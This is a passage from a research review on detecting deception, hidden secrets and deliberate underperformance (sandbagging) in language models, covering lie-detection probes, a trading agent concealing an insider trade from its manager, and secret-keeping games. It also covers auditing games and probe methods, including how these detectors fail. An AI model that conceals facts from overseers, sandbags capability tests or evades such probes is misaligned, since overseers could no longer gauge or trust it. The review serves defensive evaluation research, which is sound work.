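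Across eight trained models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gave a median of 0.913. So a model's probabilities can contain useful information about its honesty even when it always answers "yes".

The probe's weakest result may come from a model that wasn't lying. This model had learned to do badly at mathematics and deny it, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal. Another model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers but not to free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the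 same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that a model may hold a belief in one setting and not in another.

These experiments test facts and goals that came from training or the conversation, not a choice that a model made silently a few turns earlier. In a further experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept exam questions on which a model had given the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that made it switch. The probe could detect whether the model's final answer contradicted its usual one. But it read the model's state after a follow-up question, when the model could have worked out the exam question again. A high score therefore shows that the information is available at that point, but doesn't show that it was present when the model gave its answer.

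A probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany lying. Many researchers train probes by telling a model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half. The label then describes the instruction, and not whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the two agree on the trials where they could differ:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

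where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 98% when told to deceive, the labels agree 98% of the time. A probe could then score extremely well by reading only the instruction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant, which they checked with five samples per question. Many probes failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt.

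Further tests separated truth from things that usually go with it. In one, the model had to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects instruction-following would score the wrong one higher. Other tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or gave a character a false private belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on answers that also broke instructions, passed every test.

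A good probe may detect the conflict if the model stored an answer and then denied it. If the model had no answer to contradict, the meaning of the probe's score is unclear. A high score might reflect the model's uncertainty, and a low score might mean only that the reply was likely.

### Does the listener's knowledge matter?

Even a model that prefers a false answer isn't necessarily deceitful in Shkolnikov's sense, because it may prefer that answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. If the purpose is to mislead, the preference should weaken when the listener already knows the truth.

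He tested this with a fictional trading system called Alpha, which receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it, and then has to answer its manager, Amy. One question was whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. In one version, Amy knows nothing about the trade beyond what Alpha reports. In the other, she has seen the tip. The measure is the share of probability that goes to the concealing answer:

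q = P(conceal) / [P(conceal) + P(admit)].

With no money at stake in the answer, q was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma when Amy didn't know, and 13 points higher for Qwen. The differences depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions they were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones they were only 8 and 1.

The description of what Amy knew changed the answers, but the reason is uncertain. The version in which she knows also repeats that Alpha heard about the merger early, which could make the truthful answer more likely whoever is listening. A follow-up designed to isolate the effect of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

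Other changes to the prompt give little sign of a consistent plan. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains. The same instruction increased concealment by 3 points when concealment would lose the gains, although a system pursuing returns should then have become more willing to admit the trade. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they understood the payoffs. Adding a sentence that told Alpha to pass the trade off as the result of public analysis had a much larger effect, raising concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen over a prompt that gave only the goal and the cost of disclosure.

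All the relevant facts were in the text when the model answered, so it could have worked out its reply to Amy then. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had decided earlier to deceive her.

### A procedure for checking an earlier answer

These results suggest a way to check a suspicious answer when the researcher has access to the model's probabilities:

1. **Record the probabilities at the time.** Before the draw, save the exact text, the sampling settings and the probability of every relevant answer, including different wordings of the same answer.
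2. **Branch the conversation.** Return to the point just before the suspicious answer and ask several neutral versions of the question in separate copies, with any pressure to give a false answer removed. Then return to the point where the model supposedly made its choice and do the same. Keep the suspicious answer out of every copy.
3. **Add a control with a known belief.** Run the same conversation with the fact or choice stated in the text. In one version the model should report it honestly, and in another an instruction tells it to lie. This shows whether the questions can recover a belief that exists, and what a lie looks like in this setting.
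4. **Interpret the pattern.** Compare the saved probabilities with the branches and the controls before calling anything a lie.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model favoured the true answer, but the draw picked the false one | Sampling accident |
| The model favoured the false answer, and so do the neutral branches | Mistake or false belief |
| The model favoured the false answer, but the neutral branches strongly favour the true one | Possible lie, if the neutral questions are no easier |
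| The neutral branches are spread over many answers, but the control recovers the stated one | No settled answer, so the model computed a new one each time |
| The control also fails | The check can't distinguish the explanations |

If the result suggests a lie, changing what the listener knows can help test whether the model meant to mislead that listener. The new wording shouldn't repeat the true answer in only one version, as happened with Amy.

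In the game where the model denied 7 and later revealed it, suppose the branches from "DONE" give 7 a probability of 0.4 and spread the rest over other numbers, while the control, whose text states a number, reports that number almost every time. Then the model had probably not settled on a number, so its "no" was probably not a lie. If every branch instead gives 7 a probability of 0.99, the denial is more suspicious. The control can then show whether the model says "no" to every guess. If it says "yes" when the text states that its number is 7, that habit is a poor explanation for the denial. But the model may still compute 7 only when someone asks for the number, even if it almost always arrives at 7. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations at "DONE" and see whether both the reply to "Is it 7?" and the final reveal change with them.

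## Getting a model to keep a secret, and reading the secret out

A game host, a tutor or a company's chatbot may have a good reason to keep something from the user. How well a model can do this depends on where the secret is:

- A developer can write it in the prompt, where the model can look it up at every step.
- Training can put it in the weights, so that it is available in every conversation although no text mentions it.
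- The model can write it in private notes or reasoning that the user doesn't see.
- The model can claim to have chosen it without writing it anywhere, as in the game with the number from 1 to 10.

We can be sure a secret exists if it is in the prompt, the weights or private notes, so the difficulty is keeping it hidden. If it hasn't been written down anywhere, it may not exist.

### What the Hangman theorem rules out

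In Hangman, a host thinks of a word, and another player guesses letters. The host shows where each correct letter goes. Baldelli and colleagues present a theorem about a chatbot that plays the host and can use only the visible conversation.

Let H be the conversation so far and x the player's next message. The chatbot draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x), which depends on nothing else. For each secret word s, the rules of the game require a particular reply, R(s, H, x). According to the theorem, no such chatbot can guarantee both of these conditions:

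- **Consistency:** for some fixed secret s, every reply is the one that the rules require.
- **Secrecy:** until the rules leave only one possible word, at least one other word still fits the conversation.

Suppose the board shows "_ _ _ _ e t", which fits both "planet" and "basket", and the player guesses "p". A host whose word is "planet" must put a "p" in the first space, while a host whose word is "basket" must say there is none. But the chatbot receives the same text in both cases, so its reply has the same distribution and can't match both required replies.

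This proof needs two cases, but the second never arises for a chatbot that always plays "planet". It puts the "p" in the first space every time, all its replies fit "planet", and "basket" remains possible until a guess excludes it. That meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them, so the theorem is too strong as stated. As in the number game, the proof rules out only a secret that varies between runs with the same visible text.

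The narrower result still allows a chatbot to vary its word instead of always playing "planet". The word could depend on how the user phrased the request, or on the chatbot's own first reply. For example, it could play "planet" if it happens to draw six blanks and "apple" if it draws five. Anyone with a copy of the model could work out the word from the text. The secrecy condition allows this, because it requires only that other words also fit the rules.

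Some models do have strong favourites. When Baldelli and colleagues collected the words that models revealed, the most common was "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, "python" for GPT-OSS 20B, "elephant" for Qwen3 32B and "apple" for Qwen3 235B. GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest favourite, yet it passed their consistency test in only 12% of Hangman games when it had no memory beyond the conversation. The theorem can't fully explain that failure, because the model could have passed by checking each guess against its favourite word.

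### Branching a game of Hangman

In the test, a scripted player explains the rules and starts guessing letters. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask for the secret word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word, either the revealed word or one of four others that fit the board. The model passes if it answers "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the rest.

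Baldelli and colleagues ran the same test on a more practical task, in which a medical trainee practises diagnosis. The model picks a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms. If the illness isn't fixed, the trainee could learn the wrong lesson without noticing. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of task, model and memory system, at a temperature of 0.3.

They sorted the failures into four types:

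- **Leakage:** the model names the secret before the player asks for it.
- **Over-confirmation:** it says "yes" to the revealed secret and to at least one alternative.
- **State substitution:** it denies the revealed secret but says "yes" to an alternative.
- **All denial:** it says "no" to every candidate.

No single type dominated. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied everything. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis task, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness. As in the number game, denying everything is weak evidence that a model holds no secret.

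The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

| What the model has besides the visible conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

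The existing memory systems store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. In one Hangman game, such a system saved the rules and several guessed letters, but no secret word, because none had appeared in the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems do no better than a plain model. That is true of Hangman, but less clearly of diagnosis, where one system raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50%. The same model reached only 54% when it kept all its earlier reasoning. Its strong preference for sarcoidosis may have helped here.

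### Private notes

The private notes that worked best were short, typically under 100 tokens. In one game they contained the word "puzzle", the number of lives left and the letters guessed so far. After each reply, a second call to the model gave it the private reasoning behind that reply and had it rewrite the notes. The prompt for the next turn included the updated notes, which the player couldn't see.

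Rewriting the notes every time worked better than letting the model decide whether to rewrite them in all eight combinations of model and task. The difference was largest for Qwen3 32B in Hangman, which went from 12% to 92%. Keeping all the earlier reasoning worked about as well in Hangman, but used roughly ten times as much text.

The result doesn't depend much on when the test takes place. When the researchers branched GPT-OSS 120B's Hangman games after two, four, six or eight turns, the model with notes passed 96% to 98% of the time and the plain model passed 8% to 18% of the time.

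Even with notes, however, a model can hold a stable secret and still reveal it. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the diagnosis games with any system. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that its safety training leads it to put openness ahead of the rules of the game, but they didn't test this.

The model here reads its secret from text, as in Shkolnikov's control, so these results don't show that a model can keep a secret in its activations.

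### Which products keep earlier reasoning

A reasoning model can also choose a word in its private reasoning instead of in separate notes, but the word is lost if the software deletes that reasoning after the reply.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues saw this happen in Google's Gemini 3. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY", and it drew six blanks. The user asked whether the word contained an "A". The next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no "A". The word changed but kept the same length, because the blanks were in the visible text.

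ChatGPT and Claude also played as if they had a stored word, and all three chatbots later wrote that they had none. Those replies are weak evidence, since the user had asked the chatbots to admit it if they couldn't see a word in the conversation. Gemini's two summaries are much better evidence, although they come from a single game.

Anthropic's developer interface now keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models, according to the company's documentation page *Context windows*. It still removes the reasoning for older models, including Sonnet 4.5, the version of Claude in the Hangman demonstration. Developers can override either default.

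OpenAI has also changed how it handles reasoning from earlier turns. In June 2026, its developer guide *Reasoning models* described a multi-step conversation in which the software discards reasoning after each step, though developers could pass it back around calls to outside tools. Later documentation describes a setting that carries the available reasoning from all earlier turns into the next one, on models that support it. A developer reported in the forum post *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted the setting and GPT-5.2 did not.

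Whether Gemini can still see a secret word it chose in an earlier turn depends on the application. Google returns an encrypted record of the model's reasoning with each response, and Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send these records back so that the model keeps its full context. A second Google guide, *Thought Signatures*, explains that the software checks for them only within the current turn. An application that drops the records from earlier turns will therefore get no error message, and its users may be playing Hangman with a model that no longer has access to the word it chose.

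Anyone testing a current chatbot for hidden choices should first find out what the software carries forward from one turn to the next, because the same model could pass in one application and fail in another.

### A secret word that shapes a story

When the secret is in the prompt, the model can look it up at any point and may do so at the wrong time. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice".

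None of the stories contained the secret word, but many gave it away. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. A second copy of the model guessed the word on its first try. Across all seven models, the guesser named the exact word within 20 guesses in 45 of 210 attempts.

A more sensitive test is to present two stories with different secrets and ask which story's secret was a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the second column of results, the researchers told the writer to avoid any theme, image or wording that could be associated with the secret.

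| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret can leak even when the score in the last column is low. A model that avoids everything to do with patience writes a story that looks less patient than the average story. Opus, for example, wrote about a man who smashes a plate, drives too fast and destroys a desk, so the guesser picks the other story. Anyone who knows about the instruction could reverse the guesser's answers and be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. The instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, and only 2 of 210 attempts succeeded.

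Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a secret can give it away. When told to avoid all associations with the secret, Sonnet wrote about a lighthouse in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, even though the secrets differed. In the one case where the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader with several of the stories could have picked out that one because it had no lighthouse.

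The exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 420 independent trials. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair four ways, but they used only 15 stories, so one revealing story affects 56 trials. The main result is still convincing, because the four models that leaked most also scored 60% to 78% on two other sets of words. Opus also identified DeepSeek's secrets 87% of the time, so the clues don't depend on a model recognising its own habits.

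GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. It scored below 50% on all three sets of words, and Holtzman and West take this as a sign that its stories point away from the secret even without the stronger instruction. But DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when it read the same stories.

### When a secret has less effect

Short jokes didn't reveal the secret. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a reply that stays the same can't show which secret the model was given. A story requires many choices of setting, character and event, and the secret can influence each one. Five-paragraph essays clearly revealed the secret only when Llama 4 wrote them.

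Larger models leaked more. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that bigger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied stories.

They also tried a decoy, telling the model its secret word and then telling it to focus on a different word instead, without mentioning either. For Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, about chance, while the decoy scored 71%. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 percentage points, and Sonnet hardly changed.

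In 75 stories with a decoy, the guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West conclude that a model writes towards one concept or the other, but these counts are too small to support that. If naming the secret and naming the decoy were independent, we would expect the guesser to name both in about 1.4 stories (12 × 9 / 75), so finding none is unsurprising.

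The decoy is a partial defence at best. It also needs a plausible substitute, which is easy to supply for a single word but much harder for a confidential document.

### Hinting without revealing

Some tasks require a model to reveal part of a secret on purpose. A tutor's hint, for example, should help the student without giving away the answer. In *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), a model gets a category, a list of up to twelve words and the secret word from that list, then writes a hint of at most five words. If the secret is "hat", a good hint might be "rabbit".

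Two other models judge the hint. The ally knows the secret and has to pick the real hint from a set that includes five decoys, written without knowledge of the secret. The outsider sees only the hint and the list of words, and has to pick the secret. If the ally gives the real hint a probability a, and the outsider gives the secret a probability b, then with six hints and twelve words

utility U = (a − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6), leakage L = (b − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12), score = U(1 − L).

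Both measures are 0 at or below chance and 1 at certainty. If the ally is 90% sure and the outsider is 35% sure, U is 0.88, L is 0.29 and the score is about 0.62. A hint scores 0 if it reveals everything to both of them or nothing to either.

| Source of the hint | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the category | 31% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% | 22% |
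| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 75% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 59% | 35% |
| People | 91% | 34% | 59% |

Most models' hints did worse than a hint that was just a synonym for the category, which hardly depends on the secret. The models' hints were usually clear to the ally, but nearly as clear to the outsider.

Avsian and Heck report that people did far better than the models, but the comparison favours the people in two ways. First, three people wrote a hint for each of 117 puzzles and the researchers counted only the highest-scoring hint, while the models had one attempt at each of 1,394 puzzles. Second, the researchers instructed the models to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to think about what sets it apart from the other words. A model that follows these instructions will give a lot away. The researchers describe the people's task as showing that they knew the secret without revealing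 it too directly.

A simple change to the procedure supports the view that the models can do better than these scores suggest. Avsian and Heck had each model write a hint, then a second hint based on the first. Gemma's leakage fell from 59% to 26% and its utility fell to 63%, but its score rose to 41%. Qwen3-235B improved from 26% to 34%, while GPT-5.4 barely changed.

### Secrets trained into the weights

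A favourite such as "planet" is a kind of accidental secret in the weights, since the model can produce it in any conversation without having read it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created such secrets deliberately, so that they could compare ways of finding them. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in its training data or prompt.
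- One answers as though the user has a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.
- One obeys an extra instruction that reaches it in encoded form, but won't reveal what the instruction says. Here the secret itself is in the prompt, and training supplies the ability to use it and the habit of concealing it.

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, the models trained on "gold" should consistently hint at gold when asked for hints about a word of their choice. All three kinds of model did nearly as well on these checks as ordinary models that had the secret stated in the prompt.

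A smaller model, the auditor, then guessed each secret from the secret-keeping model's reply to a question and the output of one extraction method. Some methods used only text. Others read the activations of a middle layer, either converting them directly into word scores or splitting them into features like those in an attribution graph.

When the model answered ordinary questions, the internal readouts usually helped the auditor. The same readouts from a model without the secret didn't help, except slightly with encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. So the readouts were detecting something the training had added.

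When the auditor asked for the secret outright, text alone worked better. The best methods had the model continue a conversation from an unusual point, where its trained refusal was less likely to apply. They revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. No basic method worked well for the secret word, although some combinations did better.

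Cywiński and colleagues give a good reason for the weaker readouts. A model can refuse to name its secret word just by recognising the kind of question, so its activations during the refusal may contain little about "gold". The text methods also had the advantage of producing a new reply in which the model used its secret, while the readouts had to work with the refusal. A failed reading therefore shows little about whether the secret exists, and an auditor should also take readings while the model does something that depends on the secret.

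*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, an Alignment Forum summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that internal readouts worked best in one of the three settings. But the researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models on almost nothing except the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made the readouts for the secret word unrealistically good. In the revised version they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the text methods did at least as well as the internal readouts in every setting. Other studies that train a model narrowly on one secret and then find it easily may have the same flaw.

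### A reader that learns not to report

Jo used an activation oracle to look for "walk" in the car-wash problem. An auditor can also use one to look for a trained secret, by asking it which word another model is hiding. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle gets better at this if it trains on the activations of the model under investigation.

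The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints, and others refused to discuss the word. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from either the original model or one of these copies. They used the same training questions and procedure for every oracle, so only the source of the activations differed.

For the models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the oracles named the exact word this often:

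| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had particular trouble reading "leaf", though it could still read other words. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested this oracle on a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", it gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf". An oracle trained on the "moon" model gave "leaf" the higher probability.

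One plausible explanation is that a trace of "leaf" was present throughout the oracle's training but was rarely the answer to a question, so the oracle could do better by learning to ignore it.

A probe on a late layer of the oracle could still tell which of the five words the other model was hiding, well above chance, even though the oracle's own output often ranked that word poorly. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word more than undoing it anywhere else. So the failure seems to come from how the oracle turns information into an answer. The probe result is uncertain, though, because a probe can learn to recognise a particular trained copy of the model from traces other than the word itself.

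The effect was much smaller with the models that refused to discuss their word, partly because every oracle did poorly on them. All the experiments used the same base model and five simple words. Still, they show that an oracle can fail to report something present in the activations it reads. An auditor can guard against this by also querying an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, and by testing both oracles on a model with a known secret of the same kind.

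## Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model can hide an ability, just as it can hide a word or a fact. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

In 2024, Van der Weij and colleagues formally defined "sandbagging" for tests of AI models' abilities. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it then got questions wrong that it answered correctly under other instructions. Another group told a model in its prompt that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

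A low score alone doesn't show sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the model answers it correctly in an ordinary setting and wrongly in the test, and a second language model finds signs in the transcript that the error was deliberate. When the transcript contains no such signs, an auditor has to rely on the pattern of scores, the model's activations, or changes to the model.

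### Two ways to reach a wrong answer

A model that deliberately underperforms when asked for the capital of France may work out "Paris" and then answer "Lyon". Or something in the prompt may stop it from working out the answer, so that it picks a response without "Paris" ever appearing in its activations. The model is able to answer correctly in both cases, but a probe can find a suppressed answer only in the first.

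So a negative probe result can't rule out deliberate underperformance. The model may not know the answer, may know it but not have worked it out this time, or may represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

A failed truth probe is poor evidence that the truth is missing from a model's activations. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a Gemma model learned through rewards to tell an ally the true value of a setting and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe may have learned to detect the rewarded answer, which is always the truth in conversations with the ally. The experiment doesn't show that the model had worked anything out, because the prompt stated the true value.

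### What a score can show

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. It would score 0 only about once in three trillion tests. A model that can identify every right answer will score 0 if it always picks a different option, so a score of 0 is strong evidence that the model identified the right answers and avoided them.

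On 100 four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always picks option C will get about 25 right, about what it would get by guessing, even if it knows every answer. A model that underperforms only slightly will score above chance. Testing for below-chance scores can therefore catch only extreme cases.

Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake an impairment. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, applied it to three small models, using ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. The lowest score was 15.6%.

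When told to underperform, two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly gave the same answers as before. But they could use their knowledge to avoid right answers. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%.

Llama-3-8B underperformed mainly by favouring options in the middle of the list. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options in 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after, although every question now had a different option at E. With the options rotated, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. When answering honestly, it averaged 38%.

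Cacioli concludes that the model chooses mainly by position. The content of the question still matters, because a model that chose E half the time regardless of the question would be right only half the time when the answer was at E. Llama's choices seem to reflect a strong bias toward certain letters and, to some extent, which answer is correct. An uneven distribution of letters could be a useful sign of deliberate underperformance, but the evidence comes from one model, and nobody has measured how often this test would wrongly flag honest models.

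### The UK auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods under more realistic conditions at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models deliberately underperformed, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both did better when the prompt contained a hidden password, which confirmed that they had the ability. The other three models were benign, although two had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. For comparison, the blue team also had a small model that it knew was benign.

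In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
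| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It wrongly accused all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. That means it classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

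The percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates. The correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was also partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning problems where Oak wasn't sandbagging.

**Behavioural tests** did badly. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half. Changing the prompt often raised benign models' scores as much as Cedar's. Questioning the models directly didn't help either, and ordinary models can give false confessions. When Cooney and colleagues asked 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging, Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered "yes" to three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to six.

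**Internal probes** were more promising. The blue team trained them to separate honest from dishonest statements, so the probes were meant to detect deception, not a suppressed answer. On many tests, probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the comparison model. Cedar's scores were also higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after Taylor and colleagues controlled for whether its answers were correct. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect when Oak was sandbagging, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In separate work, AISI found that its probes generally did worse on models trained to sandbag than on models that had only been told to.

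**Further training** worked best. The blue team took four of the five models, trained each repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task, and then tested it on the task's other questions. Cedar always scored higher after this training than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

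Benign models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The gain can also exaggerate how much a model was holding back. Oak's score rose by more than the 13 points that the password added. Tic-tac-toe was a particularly bad test because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

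One blue team and ten models, five of them from a trial game, are too few to estimate error rates for any of these methods. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform. A model that had to reason about whether to sandbag might reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, or might resist further training more strongly. When AISI checked its past test runs on a wide range of models, it found no evidence of sandbagging.

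### Finding the right answer behind a wrong one

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) looked for the suppressed answer itself. The method is based on a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for signs of recognition.

The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the researcher saves the activation at the last token of each option. Over a set of questions the model can answer, the researcher averages the difference between the activation x at the right option and the mean activation over the wrong ones:

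w = average of (x_right − mean of x_wrong).

On a new question, each option j gets the score rⱼ = xⱼ·w, and the option with the highest score is the one the model seems to represent as correct. If the scores for Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille are 1.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model answers "Lyon", the gap between the highest score and the score of its answer is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. A large gap suggests that the model represented one option as correct but gave another.

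In eight models told to answer wrongly, this probing method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In one model trained to sandbag, a version of the probe fitted before that training found the concealed answer 82% of the time. A predictor that used only the text found it 30% of the time, so the probe was detecting much more than clues in the wording.

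These results are good evidence that some models represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the options shown to the model include the right answer, which is easier to recognise than to work out alone. When there were no options and Dingeto assembled candidates from the model's own answers, the method found the right one 74% of the time, compared with 68% from the text alone. The method also did worse on a model trained to imitate a weaker one, finding 63% of concealed answers.

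To detect sandbagging, the method has to distinguish an answer the model is hiding from one it doesn't know. Its AUROC was 0.72 on the first trained model and 0.85 to 0.89 on two models that other researchers had built. Combining the method with the model's output probabilities raised the AUROC to at least 0.90 on those two. But the method requires a copy of the model from before it learned to sandbag, which an auditor may not have. Dingeto also found that the method fails on models trained to defeat it.

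### Honest mistakes leave traces too

Finding the right answer in a model's activations doesn't show that the model's error was deliberate. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had picked the wrong value in a task with competing variables, though nobody had asked or trained it to fail. The probe found the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

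A model can appear to compute the right answer and then suppress it when it is making an ordinary error, as well as when it is sandbagging. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models miscounted the letters in words even though probes could find information about the right count, and the late layers then made the right answer less likely. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small Llama model given examples with misleading labels. A readout from the middle layers gave the right answer nearly every time, but three layers later it no longer did.

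As in other probing experiments, the probe may also compute the answer itself rather than detect it in the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes found the correct result of a calculation more than 90% of the time even when the model got it wrong, but the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic.

On some tasks, a probe finds little or no sign of the answer before the model starts writing. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a model to judge a claim about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, which the model could partly follow without writing out the steps, a probe scored 0.70, where 0.50 is chance. On long paths it scored 0.58. A model might solve those long paths if it wrote out each step, so finding no answer beforehand is weak evidence about what it could do with written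 reasoning.

### When the wrong answer is settled

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, asked where in the network a model turns towards a wrong answer. They made 48 sandbagging versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They instructed some to answer wrongly and trained others to do so.

At each layer, they averaged the activations from honest runs and from sandbagging runs. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. They then changed one layer of a sandbagging run, setting the activation's component along v to its average honest value t and leaving everything else alone:

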